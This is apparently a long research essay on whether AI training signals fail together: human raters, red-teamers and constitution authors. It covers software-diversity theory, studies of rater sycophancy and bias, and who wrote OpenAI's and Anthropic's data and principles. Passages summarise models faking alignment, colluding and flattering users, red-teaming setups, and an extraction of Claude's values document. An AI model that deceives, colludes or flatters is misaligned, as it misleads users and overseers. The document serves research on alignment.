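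Let E stand for all the common influences together, and let t_A(x, e) be the probability that version A fails on case x if those influences take the value e. The model requires that the two versions fail independently once both x and e are fixed. Averaging over the possible values of E gives the joint failure probability for one case:

P(both fail on x) = t_A(x)t_B(x) + Cov_E(t_A(x, E), t_B(x, E)).

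Here t_A(x) and t_B(x) are averages over E. Averaging again over all cases gives

P(both fail) = E[t_A]E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B) + E[Cov_E(t_A(X, E), t_B(X, E) | X)].

The last term is new, and it measures how much the common influences raise or lower the two failure probabilities together on the same case.

A hypothetical developer is about to write guidelines for both its raters and its red-teamers, and there is a 50% chance that they will include an unqualified instruction to be direct. On questions like the one about the car, each group misses overconfidence 50% of the time with the instruction and 10% of the time without it. Each group's overall chance of missing it is therefore 30%, whether the guidelines are shared or separate. If two people independently wrote the guidelines for the two groups, both groups would miss it 9% of the time. With shared guidelines, both would miss it 13% of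 the time, the average of 25% with the instruction and 1% without it. The extra 4 percentage points are the covariance that the shared instruction creates.

Once the guidelines exist, the developer can check whether they contain the instruction. If they do, the chance that both groups miss the problem is 25%, not 13%. Salako and Strigini note more generally that whether two developments count as independent depends on what one treats as uncertain. A developer with a published constitution already knows its wording, so the wording is one of the things that make some cases hard for both signals.

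Salako and Strigini use "decoupling" to mean replacing a common influence on two development processes with two separate ones drawn from the same distribution, such as two sets of test cases generated by the same method. If the processes are otherwise alike and nothing else changes, decoupling never makes joint failure more likely on average. If the processes differ, this still holds as long as changing the influence never moves their failure probabilities in opposite directions, for any case or any combination of other influences. A change of deadline probably meets that condition, because extra time should help both teams with every case.

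Removing an influence without replacing it may do harm. If a manager abolishes a common test instead of replacing it with two separate ones, both programs will probably be worse. Communication can also be worthwhile even if it leads to shared errors. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 aircraft because keeping teams apart would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch mistakes in the requirements. Salako and Strigini's theorems do not determine whether such conversations do more good than harm, because that depends on the actual probabilities.

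A common influence can also reduce joint failures. For instance, a manager might let two teams choose their own algorithms but forbid them to choose the same one. One team's choice then limits the other's, and the manager hopes this will make them err on different cases. Two groups writing principles or attack prompts could follow a similar rule, though they would need some way to tell whether their approaches really differed.

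### Many raters with one bias

The same distinction between shared and separate error applies within a single signal. If an answer deserves a score of q and rater i gives it q + b + e_i, averaging reduces the individual noise, e_i, but not the shared bias, b. When the noise has an average of zero and a variance of s², the mean score of n raters has

expected squared error = b² + s²/n.

With b = 0.3 and s = 1, the expected squared error is 1.09 for one rater and 0.10 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.09, however many raters there are. Beyond about eleven raters, the bias contributes more to the error than the noise does. A developer that goes from 100 raters to 1,000 pays ten times as much to reduce the error from 0.10 to 0.091.

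Measuring disagreement between raters does not reveal the error b that they share. The difference between two raters' scores is (q + b + e_i) − (q + b + e_j) = e_i − e_j, so b cancels out. The developer can estimate s from the spread of the scores, but that spread would be the same whether b were 0 or 3.

A larger sample can make the developer more confident in a wrong figure. A standard 95% confidence interval is supposed to contain the true value 95% of the time. With the numbers above and bell-shaped noise, it would contain q, the score the answer deserves, about 84% of the time with ten raters but only about 15% of the time with a hundred, because adding raters narrows the interval around q + 0.3.

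Raters' noise may also be correlated. They might all misread one ambiguous question in the answer's favour and another against it. If the noise of any two raters has correlation r, then n raters reduce the noise only as much as a smaller number of independent raters would:

effective sample size = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation between raters' errors is r = 0.1, averaging a hundred raters reduces noise about as much as averaging nine independent ones, and no number of raters can do better than ten independent ones. This limit applies to noise that varies from question to question, so a developer can still average much of it out by asking many questions. Asking more questions does not reduce a fixed bias, because the bias shifts every answer in the same direction.

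A developer also cannot calculate r from the raters' raw scores alone. Two good raters will agree about most answers because some answers are better than others. To find out whether the raters' errors are correlated, the developer has to know the correct scores.

### When everyone uses the same tests

Testing should remove errors that get past the people who made them, but it may leave the remaining errors just as likely to be shared. Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, imagines a pool of possible faults. Two teams pick up faults from this pool independently, and each team has the same probability, s(i), of including fault i. The expected proportion of one program's faults that the other program shares is then roughly

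β = Σs(i)² / Σs(i).

Testing leaves a fraction f of the faults in each program. If the two teams find faults at random and independently, a shared fault remains in both programs only if both teams miss it, so the proportion of remaining faults that are shared falls from β to fβ. If both teams use the same tests and remove faults in the same order, they miss the same shared faults. The proportion then stays at about β, as long as the tests are no more likely to find common faults than rare ones.

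For example, suppose two programs have 20 faults each, including four that they share, and testing removes three-quarters of the faults in each, leaving five. On average, one shared fault remains in both programs if they are given the same tests, but only a quarter of a fault if they are given unrelated random tests.

Bishop concludes that using the same tests on diverse programs need not reduce the benefit of their diversity. The tests still remove faults, and they may not make the remaining faults any more alike. But his model also includes a worse case, in which testing removes rare faults first and common ones last. The shared proportion then rises towards the probability of the most common fault.

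The evidence for this model is indirect. Bishop used Knight and Leveson's data to check its assumption that programmers introduce faults independently. Under that assumption, about five of the 27 programs should have had no faults, and six had none. The number of programs containing a given fault also seemed largely unrelated to how often that fault caused failures, which suggests that testing would be about as likely to find common faults as rare ones.

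Bishop also used results from a very large programming contest. Researchers had removed the least reliable programs step by step and calculated how much more reliable pairs were than single programs. The advantage of pairs grew at first, then levelled off at around a hundredfold. In Bishop's model the limit is 1/β, so this fits a β of about 0.01. None of these data come from comparing teams that used the same tests with teams that used different ones, and Bishop calls for experiments on that question.

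Hardware engineers use a related figure, the probability that a failure in one channel comes with a common-cause failure in the others. Littlewood cites estimates between 0.07 and 0.4. He found little hard evidence on whether this probability stays constant as components improve or rises because shared causes are harder to remove.

Salako and Strigini concluded that if the two programs come from equivalent processes, generating a separate set of tests for each is at least as good on average as using one set for both. Sharing tests may still be much better than not testing at all.

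The concern for alignment training is that red-teamers may share the raters' outlook and so mostly find behaviour that the raters would also have marked down. As they work, the model's faults become fewer, but a growing proportion of those that remain are ones both groups overlook. Bishop describes a similar case in which testing removes the most widely shared faults last, although he modelled two programs under repair, whereas red-teamers attack a single model. Developers cannot tell from a falling number of successful attacks alone whether the model has become safer or the red-teamers have run out of ideas.

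### Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai tried to work out which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. They compared seven techniques with seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique may not keep a system safe. The failure modes are:

- developers being unwilling or unable to bear the cost of safety
- extreme or sudden gains in AI capability
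- models that pretend to be aligned from early in training
- collusion between AI systems
- narrow training that causes misbehaviour in many other areas
- tasks for which judging an answer is not much easier than producing it
- dangerous generalisation from alignment training.

Dung and Mai judged RLHF vulnerable to five of the seven failure modes they considered, all except cost and collusion. AI feedback is vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion, because one model rates another. So is weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the fact that all three techniques use the same training pipeline and assume that judging work is easier than doing it. A developer that combines them therefore gets less protection than the number of techniques suggests.

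Other techniques have different weaknesses. In debate, two models argue opposing sides before a human judge. Dung and Mai think this could expose a model that pretends to be aligned, but the debaters might collude. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, and they consider it safe from collusion but vulnerable to deception. If they are right, the two techniques could complement each other, as the raters and the unit-checking program do in the medical example. The techniques have not been shown to work together, and as far as Dung and Mai knew, no leading general-purpose model had yet been trained using debate.

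These are expert judgments based on the literature, and Dung and Mai describe them as exploratory. Some are inconsistent. In their table, they mark iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. Even a consistent table would not give the probability of joint failure, because two techniques may both be vulnerable to deception while one may still catch deceptive models that the other misses.

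Dung and Mai's seven failure modes do not include mistaken human values. The closest is the difficulty of judging answers, which covers a rater who can't tell whether a proof is correct but not one who understands two answers and prefers the worse one. Dung and Mai also rule out collusion between AI systems and people under RLHF, arguing that no small group has much influence over the feedback. That may be true of the raters, but the few people who hire them and write their instructions can influence all of the ratings. Adding a failure mode for shared human judgment would probably increase the overlap between RLHF and AI feedback, since people also choose the principles that the rating model applies.

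Dung and Mai recommend that researchers often give priority to techniques that fail in different conditions, even over more reliable ones. The three-signal example supports this. A fourth signal like the others, wrong 3.95% of the time, would reduce joint failures from 1.08% to 0.65%. A fourth signal that was wrong 10% of the time, but equally often in the hard and easy situations, would instead reduce them to about 0.11%.

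### What the models need as input

To put numbers into these models, a developer would need to know how often each signal errs in each kind of situation and how common those situations are. Littlewood and colleagues explain that this is rarely possible even for software, because estimating t(x) for a single case requires many separately written programs. Popov and Littlewood add in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2004) that the result depends on a variance that is difficult to estimate. For a constitution, the developer would need to know what many similar groups of authors would have written, but usually has only one document. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work dedicated to shared failures among alignment techniques, and did not measure error rates themselves.

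A developer that only wants to know about its existing signals needs less. It could collect 1,000 representative situations, establish the right behaviour in each, and record whether the ratings, the red-team data and the constitution penalise the wrong behaviour. In the three-signal example, all three would err in about eleven of the 1,000 situations. If their errors were independent, all three would err in only about one situation in 16,000. Even a modest study could therefore detect a dependence that strong.

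It is difficult to establish the right behaviour without relying on the judgment under examination. For a blind spot, the developer may be able to consult a specialist or a reference book, but for a disputed value assumption there is no agreed value of t(x) to measure.

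## Studies of whether raters make the same errors

If a hundred raters all prefer the same answer, their votes alone cannot show whether they are all wrong, so researchers have to compare the votes with something else. They can check factual claims against the truth, and advice against how things turned out for the person who received it. They can also compare a rater's quick verdict with what she would say given more time or better information.

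Someone who thinks that ratings should teach a model human values may object to any such check. On this view, there is no higher standard to test people's judgment against, and agreement among a hundred raters is evidence that the method has worked. Coyne's authority model, which lets a representative group of raters decide, rests on a similar idea.

The objection is right about taste. If nearly everyone who uses a model wants recipes to list the ingredients first, recipes that do so are better. But it is wrong about facts, because a false statement is still false no matter how many people like it.

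Many ratings involve both a value and a prediction. A rater who picks the more comforting of two replies to a widow may value her welfare and predict that comfort will help her. A whole pool of raters can share that value and be wrong about the prediction, and they can find the error only by looking at the outcome.

When people disagree about values, such as whether individual choice matters more than family duty, agreement among raters is a sign of success only if the raters hold the views they report and resemble the people whose values the model is meant to follow. If forty contractors in one city all put choice first, their agreement is weak evidence of what anyone else values, and weaker still if half of them would answer differently a week later.

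### Agreement with the user

Researchers have looked hardest for a shared error in how raters respond to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworker ratings collected by Anthropic's researchers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether an answer matched the user's views, then used these features to predict which answer the rater had chosen.

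The predictions were right for 71% of the pairs held back for testing, which was about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

This analysis could not show that the raters were wrong, because users are often right. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed persuasively. To make the agreeing answer as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers without internet access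 compared each pair.

The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The mistakes were someone else's, so vanity cannot explain their choices. They lacked knowledge that they might have found in a reference book within a few minutes. The paper lists combining more people's preferences as a possible remedy, but a majority vote would help only with misconceptions that fool fewer than half of the raters.

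In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) returned to HH-RLHF and separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and score each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement). They did the same for the datasets Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers that usually come from two different models, and Community Alignment, where people from five countries choose among four answers.

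The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
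| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The overall effect is modest. In 40% to 70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, both answers agreed with the user equally. When the answers in an HH-RLHF pair differed in how much they agreed with the user, raters chose the one that agreed more 59% of the time.

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement much more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, roughly as a careful judge would. This weakens the explanation that these raters simply liked flattery. The data could still be harmful because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, a model trained on many valid claims may learn that agreeing with users is rewarded whether or not they are right.

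Voters in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement where it was least deserved. Their preference for agreement also grew from 7.8 points when stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, while in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred responses that did not agree with invalid moral claims. That result may be chance, because the paper reports any category with more than 100 comparisons, and a figure based on so few could easily be off by several points.

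These pools of raters showed the error to different degrees, so it is not a fixed feature of human judgment. The comparison cannot show why, because the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions. One possible reason is that Arena voters judge replies to claims they made themselves, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were only asked to imagine that they had written the requests.

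The grading model is another weakness. It matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 examples. This is good evidence that it applied their idea of sycophancy, but agreement would be just as high if they and the model missed the same kind of flattery.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing ratings against outcomes. In one experiment, 804 people read about a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged one party to be in the wrong. They took that party's point of view and read an AI reply that either endorsed the party's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

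In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. The replies also made participants more certain that they were in the right, by about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second. A developer who trained a model on these quality ratings would therefore reward replies that made people less willing to reconcile.

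Whether this was an error depends on who was at fault. In the first experiment the only evidence is the verdict of Reddit users, which is another shared human judgment, and in the second nobody heard the other side. The researchers also measured intentions immediately afterwards and did not check later whether anyone had apologised.

Participants also saw only one kind of reply. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often, and a rater comparing two replies side by side might notice the omission.

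In direct comparisons reported in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the more sycophantic version of an answer only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. The even split among people could also mean that they failed to notice a flaw, because if flattery made an answer worse and raters noticed, they would choose that answer less than half the time.

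### Confident tone and length

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that raters can agree and still be wrong about facts. One group of crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, mostly written by language models, and a separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because finding them takes more work.

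To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different request. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that a poor first impression affected the other judgments.

In a second experiment, researchers used hidden instructions to make models write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers judged 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in authoritative texts. In cautious texts, they reported more factual errors than in ordinary texts, while the researchers found fewer.

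Ordinary quality control would not have caught this, because the crowdworkers in the first experiment agreed with each other at a level the researchers considered good. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Confident texts also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. This correlation is harder to interpret, since people may also call a text assertive because it is good. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, so some of the lower ratings were deserved. Hosking and colleagues avoided this problem in their error comparison by leaving out the refusals.

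They used their own checking as the standard, which they admit was not strictly unbiased, and the models date from 2023. The result fits the later finding by Fein and colleagues that reward models score unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones, although this bias can come from sources other than the raters.

The evidence on length is less clear. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines human preference data in which preferred answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. The medians are 739 and 716. These figures do not show a strong preference for long answers among the raters.

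Averages can hide a preference for longer answers. If longer answers often ramble, raters may reject them for that reason but still favour length when the content is equal. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), a paper on correcting for raters' biases, reports that the 227 raters behind the MultiPref dataset favoured longer answers and those with visible formatting. Four people judged each comparison, so the preference does not come from one eccentric rater.

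A preference for longer answers is not necessarily a mistake. A longer answer may contain a useful warning that the shorter one lacks, and headings can make instructions easier to follow. To show that raters are rewarding length itself, a study must compare an answer with a padded version that adds nothing useful. The assertiveness results are stronger evidence of error because no such comparison is needed to show that a confidently stated falsehood is wrong.

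### Ratings without a settled preference

The argument that agreement shows success depends on raters having views to agree on. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do. They draw on many survey studies in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. Other answers express what psychologists call a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

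Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which the same person sometimes rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One PRISM rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater scored one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 for harmfulness and a differently worded version at 0.

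Such extremes were unusual, but smaller inconsistencies were common. In PRISM, 20% of the repeated or near-repeated pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms 36% did. Among the PluriHarms pairs with equivalent meaning, about 71% of the ratings stayed within 15 points and 17% differed by more than 30.

The researchers then classified 44 cases in which someone had given identical material in PRISM clearly different scores. They labelled 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and only one as a real but unsettled view, and attributed the other four to confusion about the task. These proportions describe only the inconsistent cases, so they do not show that most ratings reflect no preference. Some of the variation may also come from the scale, since a person may be content with a greeting but not know whether that means 50 or 100.

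Ghafouri and colleagues worry more about judgments on matters such as political neutrality and emotional support, which a rater may never have thought about before, than about choices between a good answer and a bad one.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters also tended to give lower harm scores. The paper's abstract presents the 13.2-point difference mentioned earlier as the effect of removing inconsistent raters, but the detailed results show that it is the gap between the less consistent half of the raters and the more consistent half. The researchers could not predict who would be inconsistent from demographic, political or psychological information, so a developer could not easily screen these raters out.

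Raters who have no preference may therefore make the same error. They still have to choose, and they may all rely on the same cue, such as a confident tone or a familiar phrase. Their agreement would then reflect the cue much more than their values. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test this, but Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that it can happen when raters do not know whether a claim is true.

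### Strain as a shared influence

Raters' judgments may also change with their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress leads raters to favour replies that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. A rested rater might prefer a reply that acknowledges a user's distress and then suggests something practical. After weeks of reading about abuse and suicide, the same rater might choose one that only offers comfort.

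In a simple model, a fraction f of ratings come from people under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the comforting reply by δ. The overall probability then rises by fδ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even choice becomes 53 to 47 in favor of the comforting reply. A reward model that learned these odds exactly would score the comforting reply about 0.12 higher than the alternative.

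Further training can widen that small lead. In the ideal case, it multiplies the odds of the comforting reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the main model near its starting point. If λ were 0.1, the odds would more than triple.

Raters can make the same errors without influencing each other, because strain pushes all their judgments in the same direction. Shared working conditions could also make the noise in their ratings correlated. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

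All these numbers are invented, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim to have traced any deployed model's behaviour to its raters' working conditions. Evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers have reported high workloads, little support and repeated exposure to violent material. Little is publicly known about whether people who rank model answers work under similar conditions.

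A company with records of who rated what, and when, could test this hypothesis. If it is right, then as raters see more disturbing material, they should increasingly prefer responses that offer only comfort, mainly on prompts about distress. The hypothesis would lose support if ratings stayed stable after the company accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions.

Strain on workers could affect several training signals at once, because the same contractors may employ people for both preference ranking and safety labelling, and workers may move between the two. This could happen even if no individual contributed to both signals. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk treat this as a possibility and have no direct evidence for it.

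### Disagreement and blind spots in the same pool

By contrast, a good deal of research emphasizes how much raters differ. PRISM collects ratings from people in many countries, and DICES collects safety ratings from people of varied backgrounds, so that researchers can compare groups instead of averaging them. In their review, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite a study by Sap and colleagues in which raters' beliefs and identities affected what they labelled as toxic. They also cite Davani and colleagues, whose models sometimes predicted subjective labels better when they kept individual raters' perspectives separate.

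These studies show that raters do not share all their judgments. Gaps between two individuals call for caution, since one person may give the same reply scores 15 points apart on different days. Differences between the averages of large groups are more convincing, because much of that inconsistency cancels out.

Raters who disagree on some questions can still make the same errors on others. Suppose that 100 raters, half of them religious and half not, judge 1,000 answers. They split evenly on 300 answers about sex, death and family duty, and judge another 600 correctly. The remaining 100 each cite a scientific article that does not exist, and every rater approves them because nobody looks up the reference.

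A researcher who measures disagreement in this pool will find it in the 300 contested answers but not in the 100 with invented references, which will look as reliable as the 600 that the raters judged correctly. If the developer discards the contested answers as poor data, a practice that Ghafouri and colleagues criticise, the share of answers with an undetected error rises from 10% to 14%.

Comparing raters' votes, like comparing their scores, cancels out any bias they all share. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the votes alone are therefore not enough to distinguish such a bias from real merit. Suppose three raters are biased by 1, 2 and 3 points in favor of answers with headings. They would cast the same votes if headings were really worth one point more and their biases were 0, 1 and 2. Choosing between these descriptions requires a separate judgment about what headings are worth.

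Tests of consistency have the same gap. A rater who never checks references will approve a citation of the same invented article every time, and so will appear to have a stable preference.

Disagreement among raters can expose a blind spot if at least one of them does not share it. A mechanic among the 100 raters might give a low rating to the answer that confidently attributes a rattle to the heat shield. Her rating would be an outlier, and a majority vote would discard it. More varied raters therefore help only if one of them notices the problem and the developer asks why that rater disagreed.

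A demographically varied group of raters may still make the same errors. When Cheng and colleagues controlled for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, the effect of sycophancy on how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends hardly changed. People who differed in many other ways were susceptible to the same kind of reply. Existing datasets may not be very varied anyway. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Santy and colleagues, which found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people.

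Researchers can look for errors that everyone in a pool of raters makes by planting known faults and counting how many raters miss them, much as Sharma and colleagues did with misconceptions. This method cannot find faults that the researchers also fail to recognise, because they will not think to plant them.

### Whether other training signals share the errors

None of these studies compares raters with red-teamers or with the people who write a constitution. It is unknown whether a developer's safety staff would trust an authoritative tone less than the crowdworkers who missed factual errors in Hosking and colleagues' study, because nobody gave the staff the same texts. Raters' mistakes can therefore be used to estimate how often one signal fails, but not how often several fail on the same case.

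Two of the experiments show how a written instruction can interact with a bias in ratings. Sharma and colleagues took the reward model used to train Claude 2, which had learned partly from human ratings, and added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. When they used it to pick the best of several answers, its choices were less sycophantic than without the request. The request supplied a correction that the reward model had not reliably applied on its own.

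The corrective instruction closed only part of the gap between the original reward model and a perfect judge. Choosing from 4,096 answers by a model told to be sycophantic, the original reward model picked a sycophantic answer for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge would have done so for about 25%, because for some misconceptions there was no better answer to choose. The researchers also knew which fault they were trying to fix when they wrote the corrective instruction.

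Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that written criteria can also make a model more sycophantic. They searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make a language-model judge reward agreement, and found attractive ones such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. They then trained a small model with scoring criteria that emphasised one of these values, and again with criteria that played it down. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the value had raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points.

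The researchers were deliberately looking for problems, and values they picked at random moved the result in both directions. Still, the study shows how two signals could reward the same error without anyone intending it. Raters might choose the agreeable answer because it is pleasant to read, while the people who write the criteria ask for supportiveness because they want the model to be kind. Whether this happens in practice depends on what developers write in their principles and instructions, and on who writes them.

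## Who writes the constitutions, instructions and attack prompts

If raters trust a confident tone too much, other training signals can correct the error only if the people who produce those signals do not share it. Developers have published some information about who these people are and how they were chosen and instructed. Two detailed accounts, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, date from 2022. They concern models that are long out of date, and the companies may organise the work differently now, but the accounts show how few people can produce several signals.

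### OpenAI's raters in 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-part screening process. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate requests, and the researchers scored these replies out of seven. Finally, candidates said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. OpenAI asked this last question because it could not legally hire people by demographic background, and it was the only part that did not measure candidates against the researchers' judgment.

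The same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the outputs and did the main evaluations. The researchers also used the reward model, trained on the team's rankings, to decide which version of the demonstration-trained model to keep. The contractors' tastes therefore affected the training data, the choice between models and the final test.

During training, the researchers told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user, but in the final evaluations they told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. So an evaluator could mark down a pleasing falsehood that training had rewarded, but only if they noticed it was false.

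The evidence does not suggest that screening made the ratings alike, and dropping the agreement test would probably not have changed them much. The researchers hired a second group of contractors from the same suppliers without screening them. This group agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team, and preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often. The researchers also divided the screened team into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, only slightly below the 72.4% they achieved for the raters they were trained on. Much of this agreement may have arisen because some answers were better than others.

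Only 19 contractors answered a survey about their backgrounds. Three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each (about four people), followed by American, at 17%. To save money, the researchers had only one rater judge most comparisons, so they could not see where a second rater would have disagreed.

OpenAI's own contacts also influenced the prompts. Most prompts came from customers, and for most of the project OpenAI chose customers from a waiting list that had begun with its employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this skewed the group "toward our own networks". Requests that nobody in those networks would make were unlikely to reach the raters.

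### Anthropic's red-teamers in 2022

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) used a larger and less closely managed group of 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork. They made 38,961 attacks. The researchers did not know what expertise the workers had.

The researchers told workers to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them a short list of example topics. They asked workers to be creative, avoid obvious profanity and keep to one topic per attack. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined. They also encouraged workers to choose topics they could tolerate, which may have reduced the number of attacks on the subjects most people find distressing.

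About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, averaging about 620 each, while the rest averaged fewer than 30. If those 50 people never thought of a certain kind of failure, only the remaining fifth of the attacks could have tested for it.

Of the 115 workers who answered a background survey, most were white and 66% had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% of the American public in census data. The researchers collected the data anonymously, so they could not check whether people from different backgrounds attacked the model in different ways.

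In this study, the red-teamers were also raters. After each turn of a conversation, the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers used the choices from 17,739 of these attacks to train a reward model for harmlessness. They used it to train or filter new models, which the red team also attacked. They measured the results with the workers' ratings of their own success and with scores from the same reward model. A harm that these workers did not recognise could be missed in the attacks, the training comparisons and both measurements.

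Ganguli and colleagues guarded against one predictable error, which is that a model can avoid all harm by refusing to help. They collected separate ratings for helpfulness and trained the reward model on both these and the harmlessness ratings. This worked even though crowdworkers were involved in both sets of ratings, because evasive answers could score well on harmlessness but poorly on helpfulness.

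Choosing different people may also help. Ganguli and colleagues compare their project with the red-teaming of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, for which OpenAI selected experts in particular fields. The experts found copyright and trademark problems, which the crowdworkers' attacks did not cover. This must be partly due to differences between the systems, since copyright is an obvious concern with images.

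The participants in *STAR* (2024), a later red-teaming project, were more ethnically varied than Anthropic's (55% were white and 24% were Black), but for logistical reasons all of them, both attackers and labellers, lived in the United States. They spent 1,614 hours on attacks and 1,622 on labelling the results. *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on a Google dialogue model, similarly acknowledges that its crowdworkers may not reflect the people who use the model. People aged 25 to 34 were over-represented.

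### The authors of the principles

Anthropic introduced its first constitution in *Constitutional AI*, a 2022 paper. Six of that paper's first ten authors are also named on the red-teaming paper, as are all of the first ten authors listed on the company's paper about helpfulness and harmlessness ratings. This overlap suggests that one group of research staff produced the ratings, the attacks and the principles, but it does not show that everyone named decided what counted as harm. The red-teaming paper has 36 authors, and author lists of that length usually include people who built the software or ran the computers.

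Much more is public about the current constitution, which Askell and colleagues published on 21 January 2026. Anthropic describes the contributors' roles in the acknowledgements. Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections and led the revision of the autumn 2025 draft. Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature, and Jared Kaplan helped set the document's direction. Holden Karnofsky commented on drafts and helped coordinate staff to support the release. Claude models wrote first drafts of some passages. Anthropic also thanks more than 30 other employees by name for their feedback, but does not say there who approved the final text.

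Some people outside the company also commented on the document. Willison (2026) counted fifteen when it came out, and a copy from June 2026 lists seventeen. They include a Catholic bishop and a priest, legal scholars such as Jonathan Zittrain, and people known for their work on AI risk, such as Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt. They are a more varied group than the authors, but the acknowledgements don't record what the commenters objected to or what Anthropic changed as a result, so readers can't tell how much independent judgment they contributed.

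Willison recounts that in late 2025 a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. The document had therefore influenced a released model before most people could criticise it.

Several people contributed to more than one of these documents, in some cases at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Askell co-authored both the InstructGPT paper, through work she did at OpenAI, and Anthropic's red-teaming paper. Jan Leike helped lead the InstructGPT team and later commented on Claude's constitution. The InstructGPT paper and the constitution both acknowledge William Saunders and Brian Green. Six of the red-teaming paper's 36 authors helped write the constitution or gave feedback on it.

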